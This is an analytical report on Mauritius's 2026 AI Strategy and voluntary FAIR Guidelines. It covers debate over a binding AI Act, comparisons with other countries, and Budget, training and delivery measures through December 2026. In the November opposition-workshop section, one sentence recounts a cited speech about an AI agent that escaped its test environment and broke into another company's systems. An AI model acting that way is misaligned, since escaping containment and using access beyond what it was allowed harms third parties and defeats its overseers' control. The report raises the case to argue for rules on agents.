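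The claim about compulsory audits could cost a company money. Neither document mentions betting or gambling, and Focus Gaming News, a trade publication likely to notice such a requirement, reports none. It expects only that the Guidelines will "influence" how operators use AI for player monitoring, fraud detection and personalised marketing. The claim is closer to the truth for fintech, because the Financial Services Commission's voluntary principles recommend regular audits for bias.

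The idea of local representatives matches a proposal by Kwet Ng, the specialist who wants a Mauritian AI Act. Ng described it to Sivaramen in an interview published on 13 April, four days after the launch. TechCabal doesn't cite Ng, so the link is a guess, but it would explain why TechCabal's account of government policy includes a rule that the government never adopted.

The evidence is stronger that the last two claims come from the 2018 strategy. The Commonwealth's summary, *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy*, lists the same tax credits and grants, and the council TechCabal describes has the same duties and mix of members as the 2018 council Digital Watch describes. TechCabal also mentions opportunities in the "ocean economy", which was one of the six main sectors in 2018, but the government doesn't use that term in the new Strategy.

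This mistake may lead TechCabal's readers to think that Mauritius is trying again to build a body it previously failed to build. The new council could end up with similar members and duties, but as of April the government had not announced either.

Compliance summaries, like news reports, can make voluntary advice sound compulsory. RegAlert's *Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2025), a summary for compliance staff, describes the Financial Services Commission's principles as non-binding but then says companies "must embed fairness by design". This may not bother a compliance officer, since following the advice is usually safe, but a loan applicant who believes the law requires a bias audit could badly overestimate her legal protection.

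### The model the government recommends

In the Strategy, the Government of Mauritius sorts other countries' approaches into four types:

- *horizontal*: one law for all sectors, as in the European Union
- *vertical*: separate rules for particular technologies, as in China
- *decentralised*: mostly voluntary standards, as in the United States
- *principles-based*: general principles that regulators apply flexibly, as in the United Kingdom

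It recommends combining the EU's emphasis on rights with the UK's flexibility. Mauritius would start with a core framework based on constitutional rights and proportionality, rather than "immediately" passing a single AI Act. Sector regulators would then write guidelines and codes of practice, supervised trials would provide evidence, and a National AI Council would coordinate the work.

The Bank of Mauritius would write the code for banks that score loan applicants, and it might require staff to review each refusal. The Higher Education Commission might write different rules for software that marks exams. The council would try to stop the two sets of rules from contradicting each other. In the Guidelines, the ministry also asks regulators to avoid such contradictions, warning that too much variation between sectors can cause confusion and leave gaps.

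It isn't clear whether the core framework would be a law. The government wants it to "empower" regulators, which suggests new legal powers. But in the same chapter it calls its governance framework an "initial, non-exhaustive and evolving reference", which sounds more like a policy paper. Without a law, each regulator would have only the powers it already has.

The government also describes the framework as "the floor, not the ceiling" for responsible AI. But its principles are voluntary, so companies can do less than they recommend, and the framework will set a true minimum only once somebody makes it binding.

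### Too few experts for a regulator?

The best argument for waiting is that Mauritius lacks the people to enforce an AI law. The ministry wrote the Guidelines for an economy with "limited administrative capacity", and Ng accepts that this is a real problem. The country has about 975 technology and outsourcing companies, most of them small, and Ng doubts that their workforce could supply a regulator, research groups, start-ups and large corporate projects at once.

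Ng nevertheless wants Parliament to create a Mauritius AI Regulatory Authority. To attract specialists, it would pay more than the civil service does, using money from the government, registration fees and foreign aid. Its staff would spend up to a year with other regulators or universities, and approved private auditors would carry out the most technical checks. In the first year it would enforce only bans and transparency rules. Assessments of high-risk systems would begin in the second and third years.

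Ng also says that passing an Act overnight, with no staff, guidance or budget, "would be worse than the status quo". Both sides want to move gradually, but the government wants to gain experience before deciding on a law, while Ng thinks the experience won't come until a law creates a body with its own funding.

Mauritian history partly supports each side. The 2018 council had no legal basis and achieved little, but the Emerging Technologies Council on AI, which was set up by law, also achieved little. A law seems to help only if it comes with a clear task and a budget.

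The capacity argument for the government's model is also weaker than it first appears. The Strategy names five regulators that could issue codes: the Financial Services Commission, the Higher Education Commission, the Bank of Mauritius, the Data Protection Commissioner and ICTA, which regulates telecommunications. If each hired its own AI specialists, Mauritius might need more of them than if it had a single regulator. But a sector regulator already understands its industry, so it may need only occasional technical help. The sensible solution would be a small team shared by all five, perhaps under the National AI Council.

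### Flexibility, for better and worse

The government's other main argument is that AI changes too fast for a detailed law. Ng partly agrees. He told Sivaramen that the EU wrote its rules on general-purpose models with GPT-4-era systems in mind, and that AI agents were already testing the limits of those rules. He proposes a law that defines AI by general principles. The regulator would review the law's technical lists every two years, and some provisions would expire unless Parliament renewed them.

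Guidelines are easier to change than legislation. The ministry could add a chapter on AI agents' permissions next month without asking Parliament, but a future minister could delete the chapter on human oversight just as easily. People who rely on a protection need some assurance that it will last, so flexibility is more valuable for technical methods than for basic rights.

A law could also hurt small firms. Ng concedes that requirements designed for "Volkswagen and Deutsche Bank" would be far too expensive for a five-person start-up in Ebène, the country's main technology district. He proposes longer deadlines, simpler paperwork, free advice and fee waivers, but admits that large foreign companies would still adapt more easily because they already have compliance departments. Limiting the law to decisions that seriously affect people would help small firms more than any of these measures,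 because most small firms would have nothing to file.

Ng's argument about trade is weaker than he suggests. He points out that a Mauritian company selling credit-scoring software in Europe has to follow the EU's AI Act whatever Mauritius does, but that also means a Mauritian Act wouldn't remove the burden. Ng also wants agreements under which Mauritius would accept the EU's assessments of AI systems. Those would make it easier for European products to enter Mauritius, but they would help Mauritian exporters only if the EU accepted Mauritian assessments in return, and the EU would have little reason to hurry.

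He is more convincing when he says that investors dislike uncertainty about who is liable for AI. TechCabal similarly describes Mauritius as betting that trust can be a competitive advantage, since an economy of roughly $15 billion can't compete on size. But an investor can't easily tell whether a company follows voluntary principles. If Mauritius wants to compete on trust, it will eventually need checks that outsiders can verify.

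### What an Act could give a refused borrower

The main objection to voluntary guidelines is that organisations can ignore them without consequence. If a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, for example, she still has no clear right to a human review.

Ng's Act would make the bank tell her that it used AI, give her the main reasons and offer a review by someone with the power to overrule the software. In court, if she showed that she had suffered harm and that AI was involved, the burden of proof would shift to the bank, which would have to disprove her claim. This would help her because the bank has the training data and everyone else's results, while she has only her own letter.

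No guideline could do this, because a ministry can't change the rules of evidence by giving advice. A guideline also couldn't enact two of Ng's other proposals, which are to allow group claims by people harmed by the same system and to give a regulator the right to inspect source code.

Ng runs the AI consultancy that published his proposals, and a demanding law would probably create work for consultants. This interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, and several of his suggestions would reduce companies' costs.

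Supporters of the government's approach could reply that sector codes will provide these protections where people need them most. That may work for borrowers, because banks and other lenders already have regulators. It would work less well for patients and job applicants, because none of the five regulators in the Strategy's list supervises hospitals or recruitment, although the Data Protection Commissioner could cover the use of personal data in both. A job applicant could therefore have much weaker rights than a borrower with an equally good complaint about AI.

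Even the meaning of "AI" could vary between regulators. The ministry doesn't define the term, but the Financial Services Commission does. Its *Guidelines on Responsible Use of AI* reuse the definition from its 2021 rules on automated investment advice, which describes AI as algorithms that pursue a goal by interpreting data and choosing the best action "according to pre-defined parameters". That definition suits a robo-adviser that follows set rules better than it suits newer models, which learn their parameters from data. If another regulator wrote its own definition, the same software could count as AI in an insurance company but not in a university.

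A short Act might be better than either extreme. It could cover only decisions with serious effects, such as those on credit, jobs, benefits and medical care, and give people the right to know that AI was involved, to hear the main reasons and to get a proper human review. The Data Protection Commissioner could enforce it with some extra staff, and sector regulators could handle the technical details. Mauritius would then have minimum legal protections without first having to build a large new authority. This would also be compatible with the Strategy, which advises against an immediate, rigid Act but not against a short one.

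### Reaching companies abroad

Any Mauritian rule would be hardest to enforce against foreign providers. Under Ng's proposal, a company that supplied AI in Mauritius would have to appoint a representative there. If the company broke the law, the regulator could act against the representative instead of pursuing a developer in California.

He dismisses the fear that companies would leave, pointing out that they adapted to the GDPR and stayed in Europe. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the EU has about 450 million people and Mauritius has 1.2 million. A large provider would go to considerable trouble to keep its European customers but might not bother to appoint anyone in Port Louis. The government would then have to choose between ignoring the breach and blocking a tool that thousands of Mauritians use.

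Ng recognises part of this problem, accepting that Mauritius can't directly regulate companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through domestic law alone. He suggests requiring local organisations to assess the risks when they build on these companies' models. This is close to the ministry's rule that buyers remain responsible for the AI they use, but Ng would make it compulsory. Regulating local buyers is probably the most realistic option for a small country, and Mauritius could require local representatives only for high-risk systems whose makers want to sell to hospitals, banks or the government.

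### How other countries compare

The EU has by far the strictest rules in this comparison, while Fiji is closest to Mauritius in size and approach. There is little recent evidence on the three African countries, so the table gives the date of the evidence used.

| Place | Approach | Binding AI rules? | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | Voluntary guidelines for all sectors, with sector codes to follow | Mainly for robo-advisers | April 2026 |
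| South Africa | Draft policy with several oversight bodies | Not from the draft itself | April 2026 |
| Kenya | Regional innovation hub and a powerful AI regulator | Unclear | April 2026 |
| Nigeria | Large-scale deployment and training, with governance still developing | Unclear | April 2026 |
| European Union | One law for all sectors | Yes | August 2026 |
| Fiji | Three frameworks for the civil service | Not yet | November 2026 |

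TechCabal reports that South Africa's draft National AI Policy proposed fines of about $530,000 or up to ten years in prison for serious ethical breaches. No later report confirms that the draft or these penalties still stood in December 2026. The figures are close to the maximum penalties in South Africa's existing data protection law, 10 million rand and ten years, so TechCabal may have mistaken existing penalties for new ones. A policy can't create a crime, so Parliament would have to pass a law before anyone could be imprisoned for these breaches.

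TechCabal writes that Kenya wants a "powerful AI sheriff", which sounds more like Ng's proposed authority than the Mauritian government's model. It describes Nigeria as more concerned with deploying AI widely and training people to use it. Each description is one sentence long, and the article made several mistakes about Mauritius, so both are weak evidence of what either country had done by the end of the year.

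The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. In April, Ng expected the rules on high-risk systems to phase in during 2026, with full enforcement by mid-2027. But in November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying those rules, so his dates may be too early.

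The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. Once the high-risk rules apply, a Mauritian outsourcing firm that screens job applicants for a French client may have to follow them. If it used the same software to screen waiters for a hotel in Grand Baie, it would have only the Guidelines and Mauritius's general laws to consider. Some Mauritian companies could therefore give foreign applicants better protection than local ones.

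In November 2026 the Fijian government was developing a Civil Service AI Policy, an AI Competency Framework and an AI Governance Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *Fiji Moves To Regulate AI In Public Services*. They are part of a digital strategy under which Fiji wants to digitise 385 of its 788 identified public services by 2030. Mauritius has already published its Guidelines, which cover companies as well as the government.

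One clear advantage of Fiji's narrower approach is that a government can order its own civil servants to follow an AI policy without waiting for a new law. It can also make sure they have the skills to follow it, which is presumably the purpose of the competency framework. Mauritius could do the same by instructing every ministry to follow the most important parts of the Guidelines, starting with a named person responsible for each AI system and a human review for anyone refused a benefit.

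## April to December 2026: what has been done since the launch

In the eight months after the launch, the government opened a small AI laboratory and added services to its KOREK! application, and Mauritius Telecom began training pupils. The government also announced a much larger training programme and started consultations on an AI law. There is far less evidence of the bodies and rules that could give the FAIR Guidelines some force, such as the National AI Council and new purchasing standards.

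### June: a target of 50,000 people

Prime Minister Ramgoolam, who is also the finance minister, presented the 2026–27 Budget on 19 June and made AI and digitisation the first of its seven pillars. He promised that within a year 50,000 Mauritians, about 4% of the population, would be "enabled or trained in practical AI use". Seeboo gives the breakdown:

| Group | Number | What the government promised them |
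|---|---|---|
| Secondary school teachers | 8,000 | Training and a personalised AI teaching tool |
| Grade 9 pupils | 12,000 | AI learning tools |
| Developers, business owners, professionals and other workers | 25,000 | Training in practical AI skills |
| Public officers | 5,000 | Training in safe and responsible use |

The words "enabled or trained" make the target easier to reach. The pupils make up almost a quarter of the total and could be counted as soon as they had the software, even if nobody taught them to question its answers. The public officers matter most for the Guidelines because some of them will have to overrule faulty recommendations about benefits or licences.

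The government set aside 25 million rupees for a National AI Learning Platform, which is to offer courses, certificates and a start-up programme. For 50,000 people, that would be 500 rupees (about US$10) each. This could pay for online courses, which cost little to copy, but not for much classroom teaching, so some of the training presumably depends on other budgets. The sum is less than 0.01% of the 266.7 billion rupees that, according to MCCI, the government plans to spend this year. Money is tight, and EY's *Mauritius Budget 2026/27 Synopsis* describes cutting public debt from 88% to 80% of GDP by June 2029 as a priority.

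The AI Innovation Start-Up Programme that Ramgoolam announced was not new. EDB Mauritius had listed a programme of the same name among the measures in the Budget a year earlier, in June 2025. It isn't clear whether it helped any start-ups in between. Allocated money may also go unspent. Capital expenditure in 2025–26 was 24.6% below budget, according to Mauritius Times' *Mauritius Budget 2026-27*.

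Shateeaum Sewpaul, who runs Excelerate Consulting, told Defi Media's *Budget 2026-2027* that making AI a pillar was the right intention, but that everything would depend on how the government carried it out. He saw the funds as a starting point.

### Factories, hospitals and police cameras

Several other Budget measures involve AI, and some could affect people's rights more than the training programme will.

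The government extended a tax credit for manufacturers by three years, to June 2029. The credit covers spending on AI, machinery and patents, and is worth 15% of that spending each year for three years. A factory that spends 1 million rupees on software to spot faulty products can take 450,000 rupees off its tax bills over three years. MCCI mentions no condition that the factory test the software or follow the Guidelines. Adding one would have been an inexpensive way to encourage companies to follow the voluntary principles, because those that ignored them would lose the credit.

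In health care, the government plans a Healthcare Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Unit to evaluate new technologies and introduce them safely. This could fill a gap, since none of the five regulators expected to write AI codes under the Strategy supervises hospitals. But because the unit would both introduce AI and judge its safety, it may find it awkward to reject a product the minister favours.

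The police plans are more sensitive. Seeboo reports that the Anti-Drug and Smuggling Unit will receive 436 million rupees and will use drones for surveillance and advanced analytics to track suspicious money. That is more than 17 times the learning platform's budget, though most of it presumably pays for things other than AI. The police will also expand the Safe City surveillance system, and the airport will get biometric gates. Ramgoolam promised in general terms to keep AI under control, but Seeboo describes no safeguard specific to any of these systems.

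The government said it would issue a National Artificial Intelligence Guideline on governance and responsible use in higher education and the civil service. This received little attention, but it may be the most important measure for the FAIR Guidelines. Because it covers the government's own staff, it could be the first part of FAIR that anybody has to follow. The government hasn't explained whether the new guideline will be compulsory or how it relates to the existing texts. A university could end up with this guideline, the FAIR Guidelines and the Higher Education Commission's guidance on AI.

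Ramgoolam also promised a new Banking Bill before the end of 2026, partly to improve consumer protection. The bill would be a suitable place to give refused borrowers a human review, but Seeboo's account of it doesn't mention AI.

### Will the training lead to jobs?

Govindah Chinapiel, a human resources specialist, doubts that training 50,000 people will by itself bring good jobs or higher pay. He told allAfrica that workers also need jobs that use their new skills and an industry that can afford to reward them, and that the Budget deals mainly with training. His point about pay is strong, because employers pay more for scarce skills, and teaching the same basic skills to tens of thousands of people makes those skills less scarce.

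He is similarly cautious about the high-tech economic zone that the government is building on about 35 hectares at Côte d'Or, in the centre of the island. Foreign companies might train and hire Mauritians there, or they might take the tax advantages and bring their own staff. He wants the government to require training and local hiring in return for the incentives.

In his August interview with the Mauritius Times, Ramtohul said that AI will change the tasks in many occupations rather than eliminate whole jobs. This is compatible with Chinapiel's worry, because a clerk can keep a job that AI has changed and still earn no more than before.

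### July: deepfakes in the National Assembly

Manoj Seeburn asked in the National Assembly about deepfakes and privacy. According to allAfrica, Ramtohul replied that the government had to protect both privacy and freedom of expression. He pointed to the Strategy and the FAIR principles, awareness campaigns, training for staff in compliance, and technical help from the Indian government.

The FAIR principles offer little protection against deepfakes. They are for organisations that want to use AI responsibly, and someone who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague is unlikely to follow them. The victim mostly needs the picture removed quickly.

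By August, Ramtohul had a more practical idea. He told a congress of human resources professionals that the government was negotiating a service-level agreement with digital platforms on matters such as removing harmful content, allAfrica reported. He argued that platforms earn about 2 billion rupees a year from the Mauritian market and owe their users more in return. Such agreements normally set response times. One that gave platforms 24 hours to remove a reported deepfake, with a penalty for delay, would do more for victims than any of the four pillars. But the platforms would have to agree to it, and there is no evidence that any had signed by December. The government was also revising its cybercrime law.

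In July, Ramtohul defended the quality of the FAIR principles by saying they matched the frameworks of the African Union and two regional blocs, and that UNDP, which helped prepare the Strategy, had validated them.

He also mentioned plans for Rodrigues, including a computer emergency response team and an AI coordination unit. Two pupils from the island were to attend AI workshops. allAfrica doesn't describe the coordination unit's tasks, but the unit could be very useful if it checked whether national systems work as well for Rodriguans as for everyone else.

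The most significant news from the exchange was that ministers were consulting the Attorney General on an AI law for 2027. In April the government had argued against passing a single AI Act "immediately", so a law in 2027 would be quick but consistent with that position.

### Parliament writes its own rules

The National Assembly also uses AI. *Towards the intelligent parliament* (2026), an article from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of parliaments, describes a transcription system that turns live debates into searchable text almost immediately. The system replaced manual work that had created backlogs. Reporters correct the drafts and still produce the official record.

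The Assembly is working on a generative AI portal as well, with UNDP's support. The portal is meant to:

- summarise debates
- search and analyse legislation
- help members to draft parliamentary questions
- analyse opinion in public consultations

The Assembly is piloting automatic translation and subtitling of debates in English, French and Creole. Staff check the output before the Assembly publishes it.

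The IPU praises the Assembly for setting up governance before introducing the technology. The Assembly had defined roles, risk management and principles, including transparency, human oversight and protection of intellectual property. The praise is fair but a little generous, because the Assembly already had the transcription system in July, when it was still developing its formal AI policy.

The Assembly based this work on data protection law and the IPU's guidelines for parliaments. The IPU doesn't mention the FAIR Guidelines. The Assembly may have started before April, and its principles overlap heavily with FAIR, so the omission has probably done no harm. But the ministry hoped the Guidelines would be a common reference point for the whole country, and one of the country's most prominent institutions seems not to have used them.

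Errors would matter most in the analysis of public consultations. A wrong word in a transcript is easy to correct against the recording, but if the software misread sarcasm in Creole, members might get a false impression of what the public wanted, with no recording to check it against.

### Mauritius Telecom builds the computers

Mauritius Telecom, the national operator, is doing much of the work that the Strategy describes. Its chief executive, Veemal Gungadin, said in Mauritius Times' *AI will not become an economic pillar because we declare it* (13 July 2026) that the company's plans are fully aligned with the government's and that he wants AI to be accessible to everyone, including small businesses.

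The company has committed 20 billion rupees to investment from 2026 to 2029, or 800 times the budget of the learning platform. That sum also covers submarine cables, connectivity and ordinary data centres, so the comparison overstates its planned spending on AI. Gungadin said that the company had turned its cloud service into a "sovereign" one during the year and was adding clusters of GPUs. The Strategy promised computing power to universities and start-ups, but he did not say how much they would get or give the number of chips.

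It has also launched airegistry.mu, a public list of AI models, agents and related tools suited to Mauritius, for example because they handle local languages or law. Gungadin calls it a "trust registry", but each provider remains responsible for its own product, so a clinic that found a medical chatbot on the list would still have to test it. "Trust registry" would be a fitting name if the company published test results next to each entry.

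Gungadin is right that infrastructure and skills have to be developed together. But he sells both, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that the national operator should supply them. A foreign cloud may be cheaper or better for some tasks, and the government should get independent advice on whether to use one.

### August: a survey without results so far

Until the summer, there was no sign that anyone had recently measured how Mauritian businesses use AI. *Mauritius Launches Business AI Adoption and Governance Survey* (Whitehead, 2026) appeared on 3 August, so the survey began around then. MCCI, the Mauritius Qualifications Authority, and the Outsourcing and Telecommunications Association of Mauritius run it.

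According to ITWeb Africa's *Mauritius launches AI readiness survey*, the survey covers how far companies have adopted AI, how ready they are for it and how they govern it, as well as opportunities and obstacles. The organisers expect the findings to inform policy. ITWeb Africa gives no sample size, questionnaire or closing date, and there is no evidence that the organisers had published results by December.

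The governance questions could be the most valuable. If they covered whether companies had heard of the Guidelines, had someone responsible for each AI system and allowed staff to overrule it, the ministry would learn how much voluntary guidance achieves. A first survey can't show progress because there is no earlier one to compare it with, but a second one in 2027 could.

The organisers will need to choose the sample carefully. Two of them represent businesses, and their members may be larger and more interested in technology than the average Mauritian firm. Companies that use AI are also more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so if only volunteers reply, the results could make adoption look much higher than it is.

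Ramtohul said at the launch that AI should complement people and not replace them. He also wants the information and communication technology industry to grow from about 5.4% of GDP to between 10% and 12%.

### 500 pupils and 24 computers

The first clear step toward the June target came in August. Le Mauricien's *TECHNOLOGIE INFORMATIQUE* reports that Mauritius Telecom and the education ministry brought about 500 pupils to an auditorium in Moka for a day on AI and cybersecurity. Experts talked about phishing, online bullying, disinformation and responsible use of AI, and showed how a tempting gift can persuade people to click on a dangerous link. Each pupil also got ten hours of free online training from Amazon Web Services.

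Five hundred students are 1% of the target, and it is debatable whether they count towards it. They were in Grades 10 and 12, while the Budget promised AI tools to Grade 9, and the day was as much about online safety as about using AI. This was still sensible to teach, and Gungadin described the day as only a beginning.

At the human resources congress that month, Ramtohul announced an upcoming programme to train 15,000 Mauritians, including civil servants, students, professionals and teachers. It is unclear whether this is his ministry's share of the 50,000, a first stage or a separate programme. The government could resolve this by publishing one running total and defining who counts as trained.

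The teachers' training was to start in mid-October, during the school holidays. Defi Media's *Plateforme nationale d'apprentissage* describes an in-person session for a group of teachers and pupils, followed by interactive videos that everyone else could watch at their own pace. There is no evidence of whether the training started on time.

Teachers would also be able to follow each pupil's progress in the AI tutor, which Mauritius Telecom is to run in a closed system. The closed system protects the data from outsiders, but most Grade 9 pupils are under 16, so the education ministry would still need consent from parents in up to 12,000 families.

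*Mauritius Doesn't Need to Build Fable. It Needs an AI Pass*, an opinion article in Le Mauricien, raises a different problem of fairness. It compares two hypothetical friends, one who has paid accounts for the best AI models and one who relies on free versions and shares a school computer with ten classmates. The tutor for Grade 9 would narrow this gap for that year group, but a Grade 12 pupil with final examinations approaching might get nothing.

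The ministry's own contribution is the AI Innovation Lab, which had opened by the end of August. Students, researchers and entrepreneurs can use its training room, which has 24 computers, and its electronics laboratory for robotics, sensors and circuit design. If a new group filled the training room every week for 50 weeks, 1,200 people would use it in a year. The lab is therefore a good place for small groups to try things out, but it can't make much difference to the 50,000.

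### KOREK! and the pension estimate

KOREK! is the application that is supposed to bring government services together. It started with a service for drivers' penalty points. By Ramtohul's account in the August interview, the government had since added:

- reports of water leaks, with help from AI
- information from the Central Electricity Board
- details of driving licences
- applications for an estimate of the State Age Pension, added that same week

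Taxi operators can also pay their road tax online, though Ramtohul didn't say whether they do so through KOREK!.

These services are the best evidence of delivery since April because people can use them, but Ramtohul described only the leak reports as using AI. The limited use of AI is not a fault in the application, since a pension estimate should follow fixed rules, which ordinary software can apply in a way that anyone can check.

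It also means that KOREK! has hardly tested the Guidelines yet. If the software misjudges a water leak, an engineer makes a wasted journey. The Guidelines will face a harder test if the government adds services that decide who qualifies for something, or puts the official DIVA in charge of them.

### What would count as success?

Ramtohul named three obstacles in the interview. Government bodies have different databases, procedures, laws and working cultures, so connecting them takes more than software. Their data lacks common standards, which a National Data Governance Strategy is supposed to address. The third obstacle is a lack of skills.

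The list is candid, and its first item is the same problem that defeated the 2018 strategy. He added that AI can make inefficiency visible, and that a blockage is harder to ignore once people can measure it. That may be optimistic, because officials can ignore a measured delay for years if no one with power over them looks at the figures.

His main measure of success was whether technology had made dealing with the state "demonstrably easier, faster and more transparent". He said that digitisation without these improvements would not count as transformation.

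The word "demonstrably" is welcome, but to show improvement the ministry would need figures from before the change, such as how long people used to wait for a licence. The measure also does not cover whether the state's decisions are correct. Software that quickly rejected eligible pensioners and sent them a clear letter would count as easier, faster and more transparent than a slow officer who decided correctly. Since the F in the ministry's own FAIR Guidelines stands for fairness, it should add the rate of wrongful decisions, broken down by group.

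Gleb Tsipursky replied to the interview in the Mauritius Times on 14 September. He agreed that Mauritius must build skills, but argued that people also need explicit rules on when AI may act alone, when it may only recommend and when somebody must check its work. Without these rules, he argued, some employees will trust polished output too much, and others will check everything so thoroughly that the software saves no time.

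He made two suggestions that go further than the Guidelines. Organisations should decide which skills their staff must keep practising without AI and test those skills from time to time, because a supervisor who has forgotten how to do the work can't spot a mistake. They should also keep a short log of errors and overruled recommendations, and use it to loosen checks where the software proves reliable and tighten them elsewhere. The ministry asks for similar records, but says less about using them to reduce checks.

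Tsipursky proposed teaching these habits in the AI Innovation Lab. It's a good and inexpensive idea, since a group of benefits officers could spend an afternoon there looking for planted errors in invented files. There is no evidence of a government reply. Ramtohul had made a related request at the August congress, asking human resources managers to write their own company rules on AI. He gave the example of a promotion letter with an employee's name and salary, which an AI platform might expose if the company used the platform without a proper licence.

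### November: an opposition workshop in Quatre-Bornes

The sharpest criticism came from politicians. On 22 November the opposition party Fron Militan Progresis (FMP) held a workshop on AI in Quatre-Bornes. Le Mauricien's *L'intelligence Artificielle* reports that party activists attended, so it was not a neutral forum.

The leader of the opposition, Chetan Baboolall, dismissed the Strategy as mostly an *effet d'annonce*, an announcement made for show. He called for an AI law, saying that Europe had one while Mauritius still had nothing, and that a small country could pass one more easily.

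The charge about the Strategy is partly fair. The lab and the KOREK! services exist but are small, and the larger projects still have no published dates. "Nothing" is an exaggeration, because the Data Protection Act and the rules on robo-advisers already bind some users of AI. He is probably right that a small parliament can pass a law quickly, but enforcing it with so few specialists would be harder. The government's answer is the law it was discussing with the Attorney General in July. Both sides therefore seem to agree that Mauritius needs a law, and it would be more useful to debate what it should contain.

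Paul Bérenger, the party's leader, also wanted regulation, though he said AI has many good uses and there is no going back. He cited a speech by Singapore's prime minister about an AI agent that OpenAI was testing, which escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems. It is a good example for Mauritius because the Guidelines say little about what agents may do.

The party's sustainable development commission, chaired by Joanna Bérenger, organised the workshop and concentrated on energy and water. The government wants an "AI City" at Côte d'Or while the country has a serious water shortage and limited electricity. In June the government had set a goal of 60% renewable energy by 2035, invited bids for 220 megawatts of solar power with batteries and promised new water supplies. Those measures are for the whole country and don't show how much electricity or water the AI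 City would need, so the criticism stands until the government publishes an estimate.

The party planned to finish a report within two months, or by late January 2027. That could be early enough to influence the AI law.

### Still missing in December

Some of what the government promised in April is easy to confuse with something else that exists.

| Promised in April | Evidence by December 2026 | Easily mistaken for it |
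|---|---|---|
| National AI Council | None that it had members or had met | The Emerging Technologies Council, listed by the OECD as *Mauritius AI Council* |
| AI Playbook | Not among the AI Unit's public documents in May | The National AI Guideline promised in the Budget |
| Regulatory sandboxes | None that one had opened | The AI Innovation Lab |
| Purchasing rules based on FAIR | None | The June changes to tender documents, which don't mention AI |
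| Registers of models and datasets | None | Mauritius Telecom's airegistry.mu |

No regulator supervises products in the lab, so it is not a sandbox. A company could build a credit-scoring program on one of the 24 computers, but it would not learn whether the Bank of Mauritius would accept the program. The Mauritius AI Unit listed the Strategy, the Guidelines, the Blueprint and the DIVA prototype in May, and it may have added a playbook later.

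There is also no evidence of an AI bill before the National Assembly, a published National AI Guideline or a new AI code from a sector regulator. This does not prove that none exists, since a ministry can appoint a council or circulate draft purchasing rules without telling the press. Eight months is a short time for a small administration.

The missing items depend on one another, which could prolong the delay. If the ministry waits for the National AI Council before starting on their shared tasks, the purchasing guidelines, sandboxes and registers will all be late. The ministry could begin with the purchasing guidelines, since public bodies sign software contracts every month and these may last for years.
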